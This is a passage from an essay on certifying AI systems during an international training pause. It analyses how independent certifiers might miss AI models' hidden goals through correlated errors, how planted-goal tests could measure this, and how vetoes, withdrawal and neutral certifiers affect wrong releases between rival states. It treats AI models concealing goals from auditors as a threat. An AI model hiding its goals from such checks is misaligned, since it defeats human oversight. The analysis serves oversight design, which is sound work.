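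Shared beliefs are harder to notice. John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in 1986 in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. The researchers ran each version on a million test cases. Most versions were very reliable, but several failed on the same cases far more often than they would have by chance, because different programmers made mistakes on the same hard inputs. AI certifiers with separate funding and data might likewise all miss the same kind of hidden goal.

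Before relying on several certifiers, the legislature could test whether they tend to make the same mistakes. It could give two of them the same 100 models, each with a planted goal, and count the goals that both missed. If each certifier missed ten and their mistakes were independent, they should have only about one miss in common. If they had six in common, the second certifier would have caught only four of the ten goals that the first one missed. It would then be better to replace one of them with a team that used a different method, such as examining the training data instead of questioning the model.

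### Certification between rival states

Suppose a pause covers two rival states, each with its own certifier and a government that can veto any rise in the training cap. If each government follows its certifier, the cap rises only when both certifiers approve, with a 1 percent chance of a wrong release and a 36 percent chance of a wrong hold. These figures assume independent mistakes, which are more plausible here than within one country because the two certifiers have different funders and work with different companies. Each would also be glad to find a fault in the other side's systems.

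Those figures only apply if both certifiers examine the same systems, which rivals are unlikely to allow for fear of losing technical secrets. If each certifier inspects only its own country's companies, one side may be ready when the other is not. The cap then rises if the certifier on the ready side correctly approves (80 percent) and the other wrongly approves (10 percent). The chance of a wrong release is 8 percent instead of 1 percent, because only one certifier has examined the dangerous systems. The rivals could reduce this problem by testing each other's audit methods: each could plant goals in a publicly available model and ask the other to find them, without showing anyone its own best model.

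#### Vetoes for other reasons

A government may also veto resumption when its certifier finds AI ready. It might think its rival would gain more from resuming, or want a concession on trade. Suppose each government agrees to resume only 80 percent of the time after its own certifier approves. When AI is ready on both sides, both certifiers and both governments then approve only about 41 percent of the time, and the pause wrongly continues the other 59 percent.

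Justified rises in the cap are much more likely to be blocked when more parties hold a veto. Finke's example covers 33 countries, China and the NATO members, all of which must normally consent to the conditions. If each country could also veto any rise in the cap, and each vetoed only 2 percent of justified rises, independently of the others, together they would still block about half of them.

#### A veto that a rival can escape

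A state that loses patience with the other's veto can leave the treaty. Whaling countries left without forcing anyone else to hunt, because Norwegian whaling did not make Britain less safe. But a state that kept its AI companies paused while its rival resumed might fall dangerously behind, so it would probably resume too. A treaty that formally requires both approvals could therefore work as if either one were enough. If each state left as soon as its own certifier approved, the chance of a wrong release would be 19 percent instead of 1 percent.

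Therefore, the more often one government vetoes a justified rise in the cap, the more likely the other is to use its right to leave, and it might leave when AI is not ready. A rule that made withdrawal harder would help only if both governments expected it to hold in a crisis.

The rivals could add a certifier from a neutral country and require two of the three to approve. They might accept this for some questions. Since 1981 a tribunal with three members appointed by Iran, three by the United States and three from other countries has decided thousands of claims between the two sides by majority vote. But those claims were mostly about money, and a government that lost a vote on its own security would be more likely to leave the agreement.

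A neutral certifier might do more good without a vote. If the two national certifiers disagreed, it could examine the disputed test and publish its finding. The government using its veto would have to say which criterion the other side had failed. It would keep the veto but would find it harder to pass off a trade dispute as a safety concern. The rivals could also let two of the three certifiers approve small rises in the cap, and require both governments to agree to large ones. Agreeing to a small rise would be less risky if either government could restore the previous cap for six months by itself. However, a government might be tempted to use that power just after its rival had built a new data centre.
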